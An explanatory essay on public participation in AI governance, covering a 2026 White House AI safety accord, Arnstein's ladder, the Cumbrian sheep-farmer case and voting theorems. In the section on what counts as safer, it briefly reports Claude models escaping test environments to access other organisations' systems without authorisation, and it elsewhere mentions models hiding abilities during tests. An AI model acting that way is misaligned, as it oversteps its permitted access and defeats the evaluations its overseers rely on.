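# Public participation in decisions about AI, and whether it makes technology safer

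## What does public participation in AI decisions mean?

Public participation is any arrangement that lets people outside a decision-making body influence its decisions, from a written comment on a draft rule to a veto. City planners, environmental agencies and health services have used it for decades. Its use for artificial intelligence (AI) is newer and mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) cites early experiments by two of those companies, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, as initial steps. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists later efforts in the United States, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI.

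Public participation in AI decisions usually means that people who hold no office have a say in a particular decision between elections. This is narrower than the influence voters already have on AI policy, which comes from electing the governments that make it. Many supporters want public participation for reasons of fairness or trust. Some also expect it to make the technology safer, which evidence could support or refute.

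### The decisions at stake

The case for asking the public may be strong for one decision about AI and weak for another. Five come up repeatedly.

- What a model may do. A model that operates a computer for its user might, for example, enter other people's systems along the way, and someone has to decide whether it may.
- Which risks are acceptable. A model that explains how viruses spread can help vaccine researchers and might also help an attacker, so someone has to settle how much danger to tolerate for the sake of the medicine.
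- Whether to release a model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).
- How fast to develop. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called that month for the leading firms to slow down, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger.
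- Who audits. A company can choose and pay the outside firm that checks its safeguards, or a government can appoint one.

AI companies currently make most of these decisions. Governments set some limits, but not always in public. In August 2026 the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large developers to clarify how it would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories resented the secrecy.

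The White House Accord on Super Intelligence states the division of labour more openly. President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes its premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the whole process, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. The signatories say it may make sense to turn these steps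 into law over time. For now the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes, and Trump called it morally binding.

Under the accord, companies still choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who qualifies to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter standards, but her example is fair. A firm could help design a company's controls, agree to a narrow scope, test those controls and issue a favourable report, which readers might take for an endorsement of the whole system.

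The accord has gained deadlines since September but was still nonbinding on 4 December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for its work, and commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of experts. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the three areas the report will cover: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability. Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027,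 according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They made a weaker commitment on the board committee, which they "will aim" to have meet by the same January date.

Members of the public have no role in any of the four layers of control. The accord's signatories mention them as a group to reassure, writing that the steps will give companies, customers and "the public confidence that the technology is operating as intended".

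### Who takes part, and how

A stakeholder is a person or organised group with an interest in a decision, such as the six companies, a trade union whose members fear for their jobs, or residents campaigning against a data centre near their homes. A lay citizen is a member of the public who has no professional or organised interest in the question and represents the wider public. One person can be both at different times. If a lottery puts one of those residents on a panel about medical advice from chatbots, she is there as a lay citizen. Stakeholders tend to know the subject and want something from the decision. Lay citizens usually have less to gain, which is a reason to invite them, but they also usually know less, which is the usual objection to inviting them.

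Deliberation is discussion in which people hear evidence and each other's reasons before they judge. A poll records the opinions people already hold. Rose cites polling in which nearly 8 in 10 Americans think it is urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, and observes that they agree far less about what to do first and whom to trust with it. A poll can measure that demand for action, but respondents rarely get a chance to learn about a rule's drawbacks or to change their minds after hearing from someone the rule would hurt.

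Since a whole country cannot easily deliberate, organisers often convene a mini-public, a small group that resembles the population and deliberates on its behalf. They usually choose its members by sortition, a lottery balanced for age, sex, region and education. Commonly, they send invitations to several thousand random addresses, then draw a group from those who accept so that it matches the census on these traits. The balancing corrects only for the traits organisers select. People who agree to spend several weekends discussing AI probably differ in curiosity or trust from those who ignore the invitation, and the census does not measure those traits.

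A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public, usually of 50 to 200 people, that meets several times and then makes recommendations. Its votes are a rough guide to the country's views. Even a perfectly random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and a panel of 15 has a margin of about 25. A 55 to 45 vote in an assembly therefore doesn't show which side the whole population would have favoured after the same meetings. A near-unanimous vote is more informative, and so are the reasons that members give.

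Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely consequences to inform decisions about it. Experts have traditionally done this work, as at the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment between 1972 and 1995. In participatory technology assessment (pTA), lay citizens deliberate and report alongside the experts. The best-known form is the Danish consensus conference, in which about 15 lay citizens question experts and write a report.

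### Degrees of influence

None of these terms specifies how much power the participants have. To describe that, people still use the scale Sherry Arnstein published in 1969 as *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Arnstein had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, and she drew her examples from federal programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, where officials often met with residents and then did what they had already planned. She considered participation without a redistribution of power an empty ritual. Her ladder has eight rungs, listed here with the most participant power at the top.

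| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's group |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | Citizen power |
| Delegated power | Citizens hold a majority of seats or a veto | Citizen power |
| Partnership | Citizens and officials share decisions under agreed rules | Citizen power |
| Placation | A few citizens sit on boards, and officials can overrule them | Tokenism |
| Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and promise nothing | Tokenism |
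| Informing | Officials announce plans and offer no channel for reply | Tokenism |
| Therapy | Officials treat people's objections as a condition to cure | Non-participation |
| Manipulation | Officials use powerless committees to win support | Non-participation |

The ladder measures how much power the public has and doesn't measure the quality of the discussion. A citizens' assembly can deliberate for months with excellent evidence and still rank as consultation if the government that convened it is free to ignore its report. The White House accord ranks no higher than the "informing" rung.

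Arnstein treated the higher rungs as better, which made sense for residents who wanted control over their own streets. That ranking is less clearly right for AI, because accidents could affect people in other countries, and full control by one group of citizens might leave everyone else with none. Arnstein admitted that her ladder was a simplification, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. Ovadya and colleagues have since proposed a scale specific to AI, called Democracy Levels, with milestones that an organisation can use to judge how far it has moved towards democratic decisions.

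An organisation's formal promise can also differ from its uptake, which is the extent to which it acts on participants' recommendations. A ministry may promise a partnership and then adopt none of the recommendations. Uptake can exceed the promise too, as when a company adopts every recommendation without having promised anything.

### Which kind of democratisation

The phrase "democratising AI" causes confusion because people use it for several goals. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four in *Democratising AI*. Democratising use means more people can use AI systems, and democratising development means more people can help build or adapt them. Democratising profits means spreading the money AI earns more widely, and democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions about AI.

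These goals can conflict. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Many more people can then use and modify it, but nobody can recall the copies, so a public that would have voted against the release can no longer prevent it. In a more familiar case, a free chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, none of whom has any say in what the next version may do. Seger and colleagues give governance the principal role because someone has to settle the trade-offs among use, development and profits, and public participation in AI decisions is a matter of governance.

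### A right, legitimacy and better decisions

People who argue for participation in governance make three separate claims, often in the same paragraph.

One argument for public participation is that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them. This is a moral claim, so it would hold even if the public chose badly, much as the right to vote does not depend on voting well.

Another argument for public participation is that giving people a say makes decisions legitimate. A decision is legitimate if people have reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. Legitimacy differs from acceptance alone, which a company could also increase by advertising. Evidence of legitimacy would show that people who know how the decision was made, and who lost the argument, consider the procedure fair and accept the result.

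For safety, the most important claim about public participation is that it improves decisions. Testing this requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without participation, and approval ratings don't provide that comparison. Rose's essay shows how easily better decisions can be confused with greater public confidence. He writes that institutionalised public input "yields superior policy outcomes" and rebuilds confidence, then cites Taiwan, where, according to its former digital minister Audrey Tang, citizens' trust in government rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020. If participation caused the rise, this supports the claim about confidence, but it doesn't show whether Taiwan's policies improved. Ovadya and colleagues are more careful. Their summary of their case mentions legitimacy, trust and public involvement, but doesn't promise safer models.

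A single decision can satisfy one claim and fail another. A well-run assembly might vote to release a model, with the government complying and the public accepting the outcome, only for a criminal to use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The public would have had its say through a fair procedure, but the decision would still have been bad. A closed committee of engineers might have rightly refused the release. The claims may be linked, for instance if people more readily obey rules they regard as legitimate, but each link needs its own evidence.

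### What would count as safer

"Safer" is easily confused with "more cautious". Banning a harmless use of AI is cautious but makes nobody safer, so "safer" should be defined in terms that an observer could check.

One sign that technology has become safer is that people find hazards earlier. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. A process that exposed the weakness before any model reached the internet would have made the technology safer in this sense. Another sign is that companies adopt safeguards they would otherwise have left out, or obey rules they would otherwise have broken, particularly when obeying puts them at a disadvantage. As a modest example, an observer can check whether a company has an external auditor by the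 accord's deadline. The remaining sign is a reduction in harm itself, meaning fewer deaths, injuries, thefts or attacks.

Reduced harm is the goal, and the other three signs are only steps towards it. A company can adopt a safeguard that does not work, or follow a rule aimed at the wrong danger. But harm is also the hardest of the four to measure. Reported incidents may rise because companies have begun to look for them, so the record can get worse even as the technology gets safer. The disasters that most worry people are also rare or have never happened. A disaster with a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year would still not occur in a ten-year period about four times in five.

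A safety improvement that follows public participation may have another cause, since companies and governments also change their practices for other reasons, such as an accident, a lawsuit or a competitor's example. Crediting participation calls for evidence that participants asked for something the deciding body was not already planning, and that the body then did it. Participation might also work before anyone recommends anything, if a company fixes a fault because it expects public questions, but that kind of influence leaves very little evidence.

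## Why might wider participation make a technology safer?

People who expect public participation to make technology safer give five main reasons. Affected people may know of hazards that experts miss. Large or varied groups may judge better than small, uniform ones. Decisions about acceptable risk rest partly on values, where experts have no special authority. Outsiders have less reason than a developer to overlook harm. People may also follow rules more faithfully if they helped write them. Who should participate depends on the reason, and some reasons are stronger than others.

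### What affected people know

People who live or work with a hazard know some facts about it that no one else does. Decision-makers who don't consult them will miss these facts and may choose the wrong safeguard.

The best-known evidence for this comes from sheep farming in Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills there. Officials said the caesium would have no effect, then on 20 June banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area for three weeks. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne used interviews with the hill farmers to trace what went wrong.

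*The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) explains where the three weeks came from. A lamb excretes about half its caesium every 12 days. Samples of Cumbrian lamb in May had reached 1,500 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), above the official limit of 1,000. On clean grass, a lamb at that level would have fallen below the limit in about a week.

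The grass kept absorbing caesium, and the lambs kept eating it, because caesium stays mobile in the acid, peaty soil of the Cumbrian hills. Scientists had studied it in lowland clay soils, which bind it so that plants cannot take it up. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. By Nisbet's count, the restrictions initially affected about 9,000 farms across the United Kingdom, and the last ones did not end until June 2012.

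The farmers knew better than the experts on at least two practical matters. Officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures, but hill farms have very little valley grass, which one farmer said would "be reduced to a desert in days". Scientists also spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on test plots and fenced sheep in to compare the results. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given.

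But Wynne does not credit the farmers with spotting the most damaging mistake, the one about soil. Some ecologists told him that they had known the contamination would last and had warned the government, but that the physical scientists who dominated its advisory system ignored them. The government might therefore have caught the main error by listening to a wider range of experts, even without consulting farmers.

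The farmers were roughly half right about the source of the caesium. Many blamed the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where officials had kept much about a 1957 reactor fire secret. Scientists ruled Sellafield out by comparing two forms of caesium, one of which decays much faster than the other. The ratio between them was about ten to one in material from Sellafield and two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl. Officials later admitted that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had based their view largely on their experience of official secrecy, which gave them good reason to be suspicious but couldn't show where the caesium came from.

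It is also doubtful that ignoring the farmers made anyone's food less safe. The government soon began testing live sheep before they could go to slaughter. In 1989 inspectors checked more than 11,000 carcasses from the restricted areas and found none over the limit. The bad advice mostly hurt the farmers, who lost money, time and healthy animals.

Listening to farmers later did not lead directly to a better rule either. Nisbet reports that during the first 20 years, the farmers, local officials and scientists who discussed the controls overwhelmingly favoured continuing to test every sheep. The policy changed after new international guidance led the Food Standards Agency to estimate how much radiation people were getting from the lamb. Even people who ate a lot of it would receive at most about 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1. By then, the cautious controls were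 barely reducing doses that were already low.

Officials in Cumbria seem to have repeated the original mistake during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. An interviewee in *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic* said that helicopters searched in May for half a million sheep that appeared in old June figures, and that officials would not listen to an explanation of how sheep numbers differ by season. This is one person's account, but it fits what Wynne found.

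The same kind of knowledge can matter for software. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a program that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. The city describes the program in a public register of algorithms. The researchers asked municipal staff, ombudsman staff and civil society groups to mark gaps on a map of the system, then used their answers in a safety analysis. One ombudsman employee pointed out that the program might draw on out-of-date records, so a caseworker who trusted it could wrongly refuse someone benefits. The researchers also read the city's impact assessment, in which the city gave no error rate and dismissed errors as too marginal to count. The register alone would not have revealed these plausible hazards. But the study had only eight participants, none of whom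 took part as a benefit claimant, and its accident scenarios were hypothetical.

Supporters of participation in AI often combine the argument from knowledge with other arguments. In November 2024, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Columbia University gathered more than 45 AI researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) sets out four reasons from the meeting for seeking collective input on AI safety.

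- Many people hold a piece of the relevant knowledge, including knowledge of failures in real use that developers have missed.
- Outside input offsets conflicts of interest, because an institution's incentives often run against safety.
- People affected by AI should have a voice in it, and giving them one builds legitimacy and trust.
- Collective input strengthens public laboratories and independent researchers, so that knowledge and influence do not collect in a few large companies.

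The reason about voice mainly concerns rights and legitimacy. The other three could bear on safety, but participants in the convening offered them as arguments and did not test whether public input had made any system safer. Spreading influence among many groups is also a central aim of plurality, the programme Audrey Tang, who co-wrote the paper, has helped develop.

### Numbers and diversity

Participation might also help when nobody involved has special knowledge. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument, now called the Condorcet jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, and each voter judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

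With three voters who are each right with probability 0.6, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432. Adding these gives 0.648, so the majority has about a 65 per cent chance of being right. The figures below show the results of the same calculation for larger groups, and for voters who are each right with probability 0.4.

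| Voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Adding voters makes decisions worse if the typical voter is more often wrong than right. On a technical question where appearances can mislead, such as whether a new model can hide its abilities during a test, it isn't obvious whether a typical member of the public would be right more often than wrong.

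Independence is even harder to secure. Suppose all 101 voters read the same briefing, which is sound three times in four. Each voter has a 0.7 probability of being right when the briefing is sound and 0.3 when it is misleading, so the average voter is still right 60 per cent of the time. But the majority is almost always right when the briefing is sound and almost always wrong when it isn't, so it is right about 75 per cent of the time overall. That is no better than 11 independent voters would do, and adding a million more voters who read the same briefing would not improve it.

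Members of a citizens' assembly may make similar errors because they hear the same witnesses and then talk to one another, even if deliberation makes each of them more accurate. Experts have the same problem, as happened when the scientists all relied on research into clay soils. Outsiders help most if they bring different information, and an organiser can encourage this by letting members choose some of the witnesses.

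Lu Hong and Scott Page proposed a different argument for diversity in 2004. Their theorem concerns people who search for a solution together, each starting from the best answer the others have found. For example, a team might be choosing among three chatbot safeguards, which stop 50, 90 and 100 of every 100 attacks. Ann can get from the worst safeguard to the middle one but can't improve on it. Ben can get from the middle one to the best but can't improve on the worst. If they are equally likely to start from any of the three, Ann alone stops 93 attacks on average and Ben alone stops 83. Two people with Ann's skills still stop 93 because they get stuck in the same place, while Ann and Ben together always reach the safeguard that stops all 100.

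Hong and Page's theorem generalises this. They assume that nobody can find the best solution from every starting point, that someone in the pool can improve on any lesser solution, and that one type of searcher is best on average. They conclude that, if the pool and the team are large enough, a randomly drawn team will almost surely outperform an equally large team of the best individuals. In a very large pool, the best individuals search in nearly the same way, so they get stuck on the same solutions, while a large random team will include somebody who can improve on those solutions.

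Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, used this result in a defence of democracy. She reasons that if diversity makes a group good at solving problems, the simplest way to increase it is to include everyone. She calls the extended version the "Numbers Trump Ability Theorem", as quoted in Romaniega's *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023).

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". She found an error in how they stated their theorem and argued that, once corrected, it does little more than restate its assumptions. Hong and Page assume that someone in the pool can always improve on any answer short of the best, then compare a team containing all such people with a team of near-identical people who get stuck. Thompson also attributed the success of their computer simulations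 to randomness and denied that their work showed anything about diversity among people.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn replies that her criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics. He accepts, however, that her point about randomness matters for defences of democracy. Even if Kuehn is right that the theorem is valid, it may not describe an actual public. Romaniega objects that all the theorems Landemore relies on, including Condorcet's, assume some ability and knowledge. The chatbot example supports his objection, because Ben is useful only for a skill that Ann lacks. A million people who could not improve on her answer would add nothing.

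This argument also fails when people make the same errors. If everyone in the pool gets stuck at the middle safeguard, a larger team will too. The argument also requires Ann and Ben to agree that stopping more attacks is better, whereas people who argue about AI often disagree about which outcomes are better. The mathematics supports putting people with different useful skills on a safety team, which is a much narrower proposal than including everyone.

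### Whose loss counts

Disagreement about outcomes gives an argument for wider participation even if lay people know no extra facts. Evidence never proves that a technology is safe, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be, which depends on whose losses count and how heavily. Technical training doesn't settle whose losses count or how heavily, so people other than technical experts should have some influence on the standard of evidence.

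In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that a manufacturer should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

A simple calculation shows how this works for a model release. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and B the loss from withholding a safe one. Releasing the model has the lower expected loss if p × H is less than (1 − p) × B, that is, if p is below B ÷ (B + H). Someone who thinks H is nine times as large as B will release the model if p is below 10 per cent, while someone who thinks H is 99 times as large will require p to be below 1 per cent. If both estimate p at 5 per cent, they will still disagree about the release, and no further test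 of the model would show which of them has weighed the losses correctly.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probability and let politicians choose the threshold. Heather Douglas answered in 2000 that similar choices come up earlier, while scientists are producing the numbers. In her main example, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who counts the borderline slides as tumours risks too much regulation, and one who leaves them out risks too little. AI evaluators face similar choices when they decide whether a model that almost completed a dangerous task has failed or passed.

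François and colleagues use cars to illustrate how safety standards reflect values. A standard can protect only the driver, or also children in the back, or also pedestrians. A larger vehicle may appeal to its buyer but increase the danger to other people on the road, so an engineer must decide whose safety counts before calling it "safe".

Sclove (2010), in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, argues that expert bodies tend to hide the value judgments in their work. He faults the US Office of Technology Assessment for sometimes obscuring these judgments and giving a misleading impression of objectivity. He also describes a structural bias among expert analysts, which comes from their shared position rather than from bribes or personal prejudice. Scientists who have spent their careers on a technology may see more promise in it than outsiders do, and a panel balanced between its supporters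 and critics may still consist entirely of well-paid professionals. Sclove thinks lay people are better at explaining moral and social concerns, and he wants them to work alongside experts. He is an advocate as well as an analyst, since he has organised citizen panels and was proposing a national network for them.

The argument about values is sound, but it does not establish that participation makes technology safer. Elected politicians could supply the values instead, and they already have a mandate to do so. People who weigh losses differently also do not always want more protection. Patients with a fatal disease, for example, may accept a risky drug sooner than a regulator would. Participation makes a technology safer for this reason only when the existing decision-makers have given too little weight to people who could be hurt.

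### The incentive to overlook harm

A developer collects most of the profit from releasing a product but pays for only part of the damage if it goes wrong. People tend to look less hard for problems they would rather not find. Reviewers who gain nothing from the release lack this motive to overlook problems, so they should often find hazards that the developer misses.

Adding independent reviewers can quickly reduce the chance that a fault goes unnoticed. If each of three reviewers misses a given fault 30 per cent of the time, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time. If all three run the same test that the developer supplied, they may all miss it 30 per cent of the time, and the extra reviewers add expense without making the fault more likely to be found.

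Wynne's study gives several examples of institutions that had reason not to look for problems. Sellafield's operators misled an official inquiry into childhood leukaemia about past discharges of radioactivity, though perhaps by accident. The agriculture ministry claimed that the high fells had not been significantly contaminated before Chernobyl. When farmers asked for caesium measurements from that period to check the claim, the ministry sent data from other places or later dates. Their request exposed a gap in the ministry's evidence that it had little reason to mention, and farmers concluded that it was either hiding the figures or had never taken any.

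Outsiders have interests of their own, however. A rival company may exaggerate a danger, and a paid auditor may want to keep the client, as Desai warned about the White House accord. Some Welsh farmers worried that ending the sheep controls would hurt the reputation of Welsh lamb, although the health risk was very low. Using several outsiders with different interests is more reliable than looking for one with no stake in the outcome.

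Outsiders also need access to information and someone who has to respond to them. De Troya's team could read the Dutch impact assessment because municipal staff cooperated. Other outsiders would have had to file a freedom-of-information request, and even then they would not have found an error rate in the assessment. A member of the public who asks a good question can do little if the company can ignore it.

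### Obedience, backlash and timing

If people are more willing to follow safety rules they helped make, participation could reduce harm even when it doesn't improve the rules themselves. For example, a strict rule that would prevent 80 per cent of accidents if everyone followed it prevents roughly 40 per cent if only half of people do. A milder rule that would prevent 60 per cent with full compliance prevents about 54 per cent if nine in ten people follow it.

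*Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, offers some support for the idea that people are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Tyler interviewed Chicago residents and found that those who considered the police and courts legitimate reported obeying the law more. But they were describing their own behaviour, and he asked about fair treatment by the authorities, which is different from helping to write the rules. In Cumbria and Wales, tests on sheep became widely accepted among farmers who helped the monitoring teams and discussed the results with them. These farmers also had a strong practical reason to cooperate, since they could not sell their sheep for slaughter without a test.

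One argument for participation is that people follow rules more willingly when they helped to write them. For frontier AI, most of the rules apply to people who work for a handful of companies, and public participation doesn't make those companies feel that they wrote the rules. The companies did help to write the White House accord. If the argument is right, they should follow it more willingly than a law imposed on them, but they also had the opportunity to keep it mild.

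Wider participation may do more to reduce backlash. Sclove argues that finding out what informed citizens think about a technology before it exists can help governments and businesses avoid costly controversy. Avoiding controversy may save money and preserve a useful product, such as a vaccine. It is less clearly good for safety, because public anger sometimes stops a dangerous project, and a consultation that calms people can leave the danger in place.

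The timing of participation matters for all of these arguments. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have built factories, customers depend on the product, and changing it is slow and expensive. Sclove similarly observes that people often understand a technology's social effects only after it has become entrenched.

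The dilemma is the usual argument for involving the public early, while a decision can still make a difference. An assembly that meets after a company has spent billions on a model will face heavy pressure to approve it. But inviting more people does not supply the knowledge that is missing early on. Lay citizens in 1995 would have struggled as much as anyone to foresee social media. They can, however, say early on which harms would be unacceptable and what evidence should halt a project, then meet again as the evidence arrives. They can also ask for measurements that will be useful later. If scientists had tested the Cumbrian fells after the 1957 fire, as the farmers thought they should have, they might have learned how caesium behaves in peat 29 years before they needed to know.

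Collingridge had less confidence in prediction than in keeping decisions easy to reverse. A company can withdraw a chatbot from its website in an afternoon, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. Early participation is more valuable for decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Who needs to take part

Organisers often invite "the public" for all five reasons, but no single group can serve them all. The argument from scattered knowledge calls for inviting affected groups, and 100 people chosen by lottery from across Britain would almost certainly have included no Cumbrian hill farmers. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Collins and Evans re-examined Wynne's case and treated the farmers as experts without certificates who had "contributory expertise", meaning enough skill in a subject to add to it. Collins and Evans separate this expertise from a citizen's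 political right to a say, and find that their approach sometimes favours more public involvement and sometimes less.

Condorcet's argument could support including lay citizens, provided that they are right more often than wrong and do not all rely on one source. Whether they meet that standard on technical topics is an empirical question. Hong and Page's argument better supports including independent experts from different fields, along with affected people who have practical skills the experts lack.

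The role of lay citizens is clearest in judgments about values, especially when a risk falls on the whole population and no organised group represents the public. When a risk falls mainly on a few people, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant, those people have a stronger claim to be heard than a random sample of the country.

Independent experts are enough for accountability, as long as they have access to the system and the developer can't dismiss them. Lay citizens might help decide who appoints those experts, but they don't have to inspect the model themselves. Acceptance depends on the people who must follow a rule or could block it. For frontier AI these are the companies and their engineers, and for a data centre they include the families living beside it.

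## What is plurality?

Plurality is a programme for building technology and institutions that help different groups cooperate, with power spread among many of them. Its best-known advocates are Audrey Tang and the economist Glen Weyl. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu, Weyl and colleagues, 2021) argued for plurality and against the goals of the AI industry. Weyl explained the philosophy in *Why I Am a Pluralist* (2022), and he and Tang wrote the book *Plurality* (2024) with dozens of volunteers. Its chapter *What is ⿻?* defines plurality as "technology for collaboration across social difference".

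Advocates of plurality believe that intelligence comes mainly from cooperation among different people. They conclude that technology should strengthen this cooperation and should not be controlled by any small group.

### Intelligence as cooperation

Siddarth and colleagues argue that people solve problems mostly through language, institutions and shared memory, and much less through individual brainpower. They cite research on early humans who were anatomically modern but improved their stone tools very slowly when they lacked ways to communicate and remember as a group. On this view, a machine that works alone copies the less important part of human intelligence.

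The essay recommends technology that adds to what people can do. It approves, for example, of AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Computers were already better than people at this task, and the predictions help medical researchers with work that only people could do. Programs that imitate existing workers are more likely to replace them.

In the chapter *Collaborative Technology and Democracy*, Weyl and Tang use the mathematical term "supermodularity" to describe how people produce more together than the sum of what they could produce apart. They expect large gains from cooperation between groups that differ, and cite the economist Oded Galor, who found that societies grow richer when they can use their diversity productively. However, his evidence is about economic growth, and a society can grow quickly while building dangerous technology.

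The argument for spreading power draws on the history of central planning. Soviet planners could not gather or use all the local details their plans depended on. Siddarth and colleagues estimate that when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, the company's roughly 150 employees directed about as much investment per person as the Soviet planning agency's staff did in 1975. (Some of the essay's writers worked for Microsoft.) The comparison shows how few people controlled the money, but not that they would repeat the planners' mistakes. Unlike a Soviet ministry, a company can lose its customers if it misjudges what people need.

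*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) explains that people's views of intelligence also affect which safety measures they favour. People who see intelligence as one general capacity expect advanced systems to pursue similar intermediate goals whatever their final purpose, which would make them harder to control. They tend to want international standards and rules based on a model's capabilities. People who see many kinds of intelligence, each suited to a context, prefer tests for particular uses, such as hospital care.

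General-purpose models have improved greatly since 2021, at tasks from programming to mathematics. This progress weakens the essay's claim that pursuing general intelligence is unproductive, but not the concern about power, because a more capable model gives more power to whoever controls it.

### Technocracy and libertarianism

Weyl and Tang present plurality as an alternative to two visions of the future, technocracy and libertarianism. In technocracy, an AI system and a small elite run much of society and give everyone enough to live well. In libertarianism, property rights and contracts protect individuals, entrepreneurs start the important projects, and anyone who dislikes a system can leave it. Weyl thinks technocracy risks authoritarian rule, while libertarianism risks conflict because people fail to coordinate.

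Weyl and Tang say both visions treat society as separate individuals plus a single whole. This leaves out the unions, religions, towns and professions that people belong to, usually several at once. Plurality gives such groups a formal role in decisions.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, offers an example in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024). Google announced that Android phones would analyse calls for signs of fraud, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, warned that this could lead to more oppressive scanning. A technocrat might put the same filter on every phone, and a libertarian might tell worried customers to buy a different phone. Weyl prefers Message Checker, a Taiwanese app whose users switch individual filters on or off, so they can refuse a filter they distrust and still have protection from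 scams.

### Quadratic funding

Advocates of plurality make the idea more precise when they design ways to vote or share out money. The best known of these is quadratic funding, which Buterin, Weyl and Zoë Hitzig devised to pay for public goods, such as parks or free software, that people can enjoy without contributing.

Donors give any amount they like to a project, and a matching fund adds a subsidy. If the donations are c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)² in total, so the number of donors matters much more than the size of each gift.

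| Donations | Calculation | Project receives | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person gives $100 | (10)² | $100 | $0 |
| 4 people give $25 each | (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² | $400 | $300 |
| 100 people give $1 each | (100 × 1)² | $10,000 | $9,900 |

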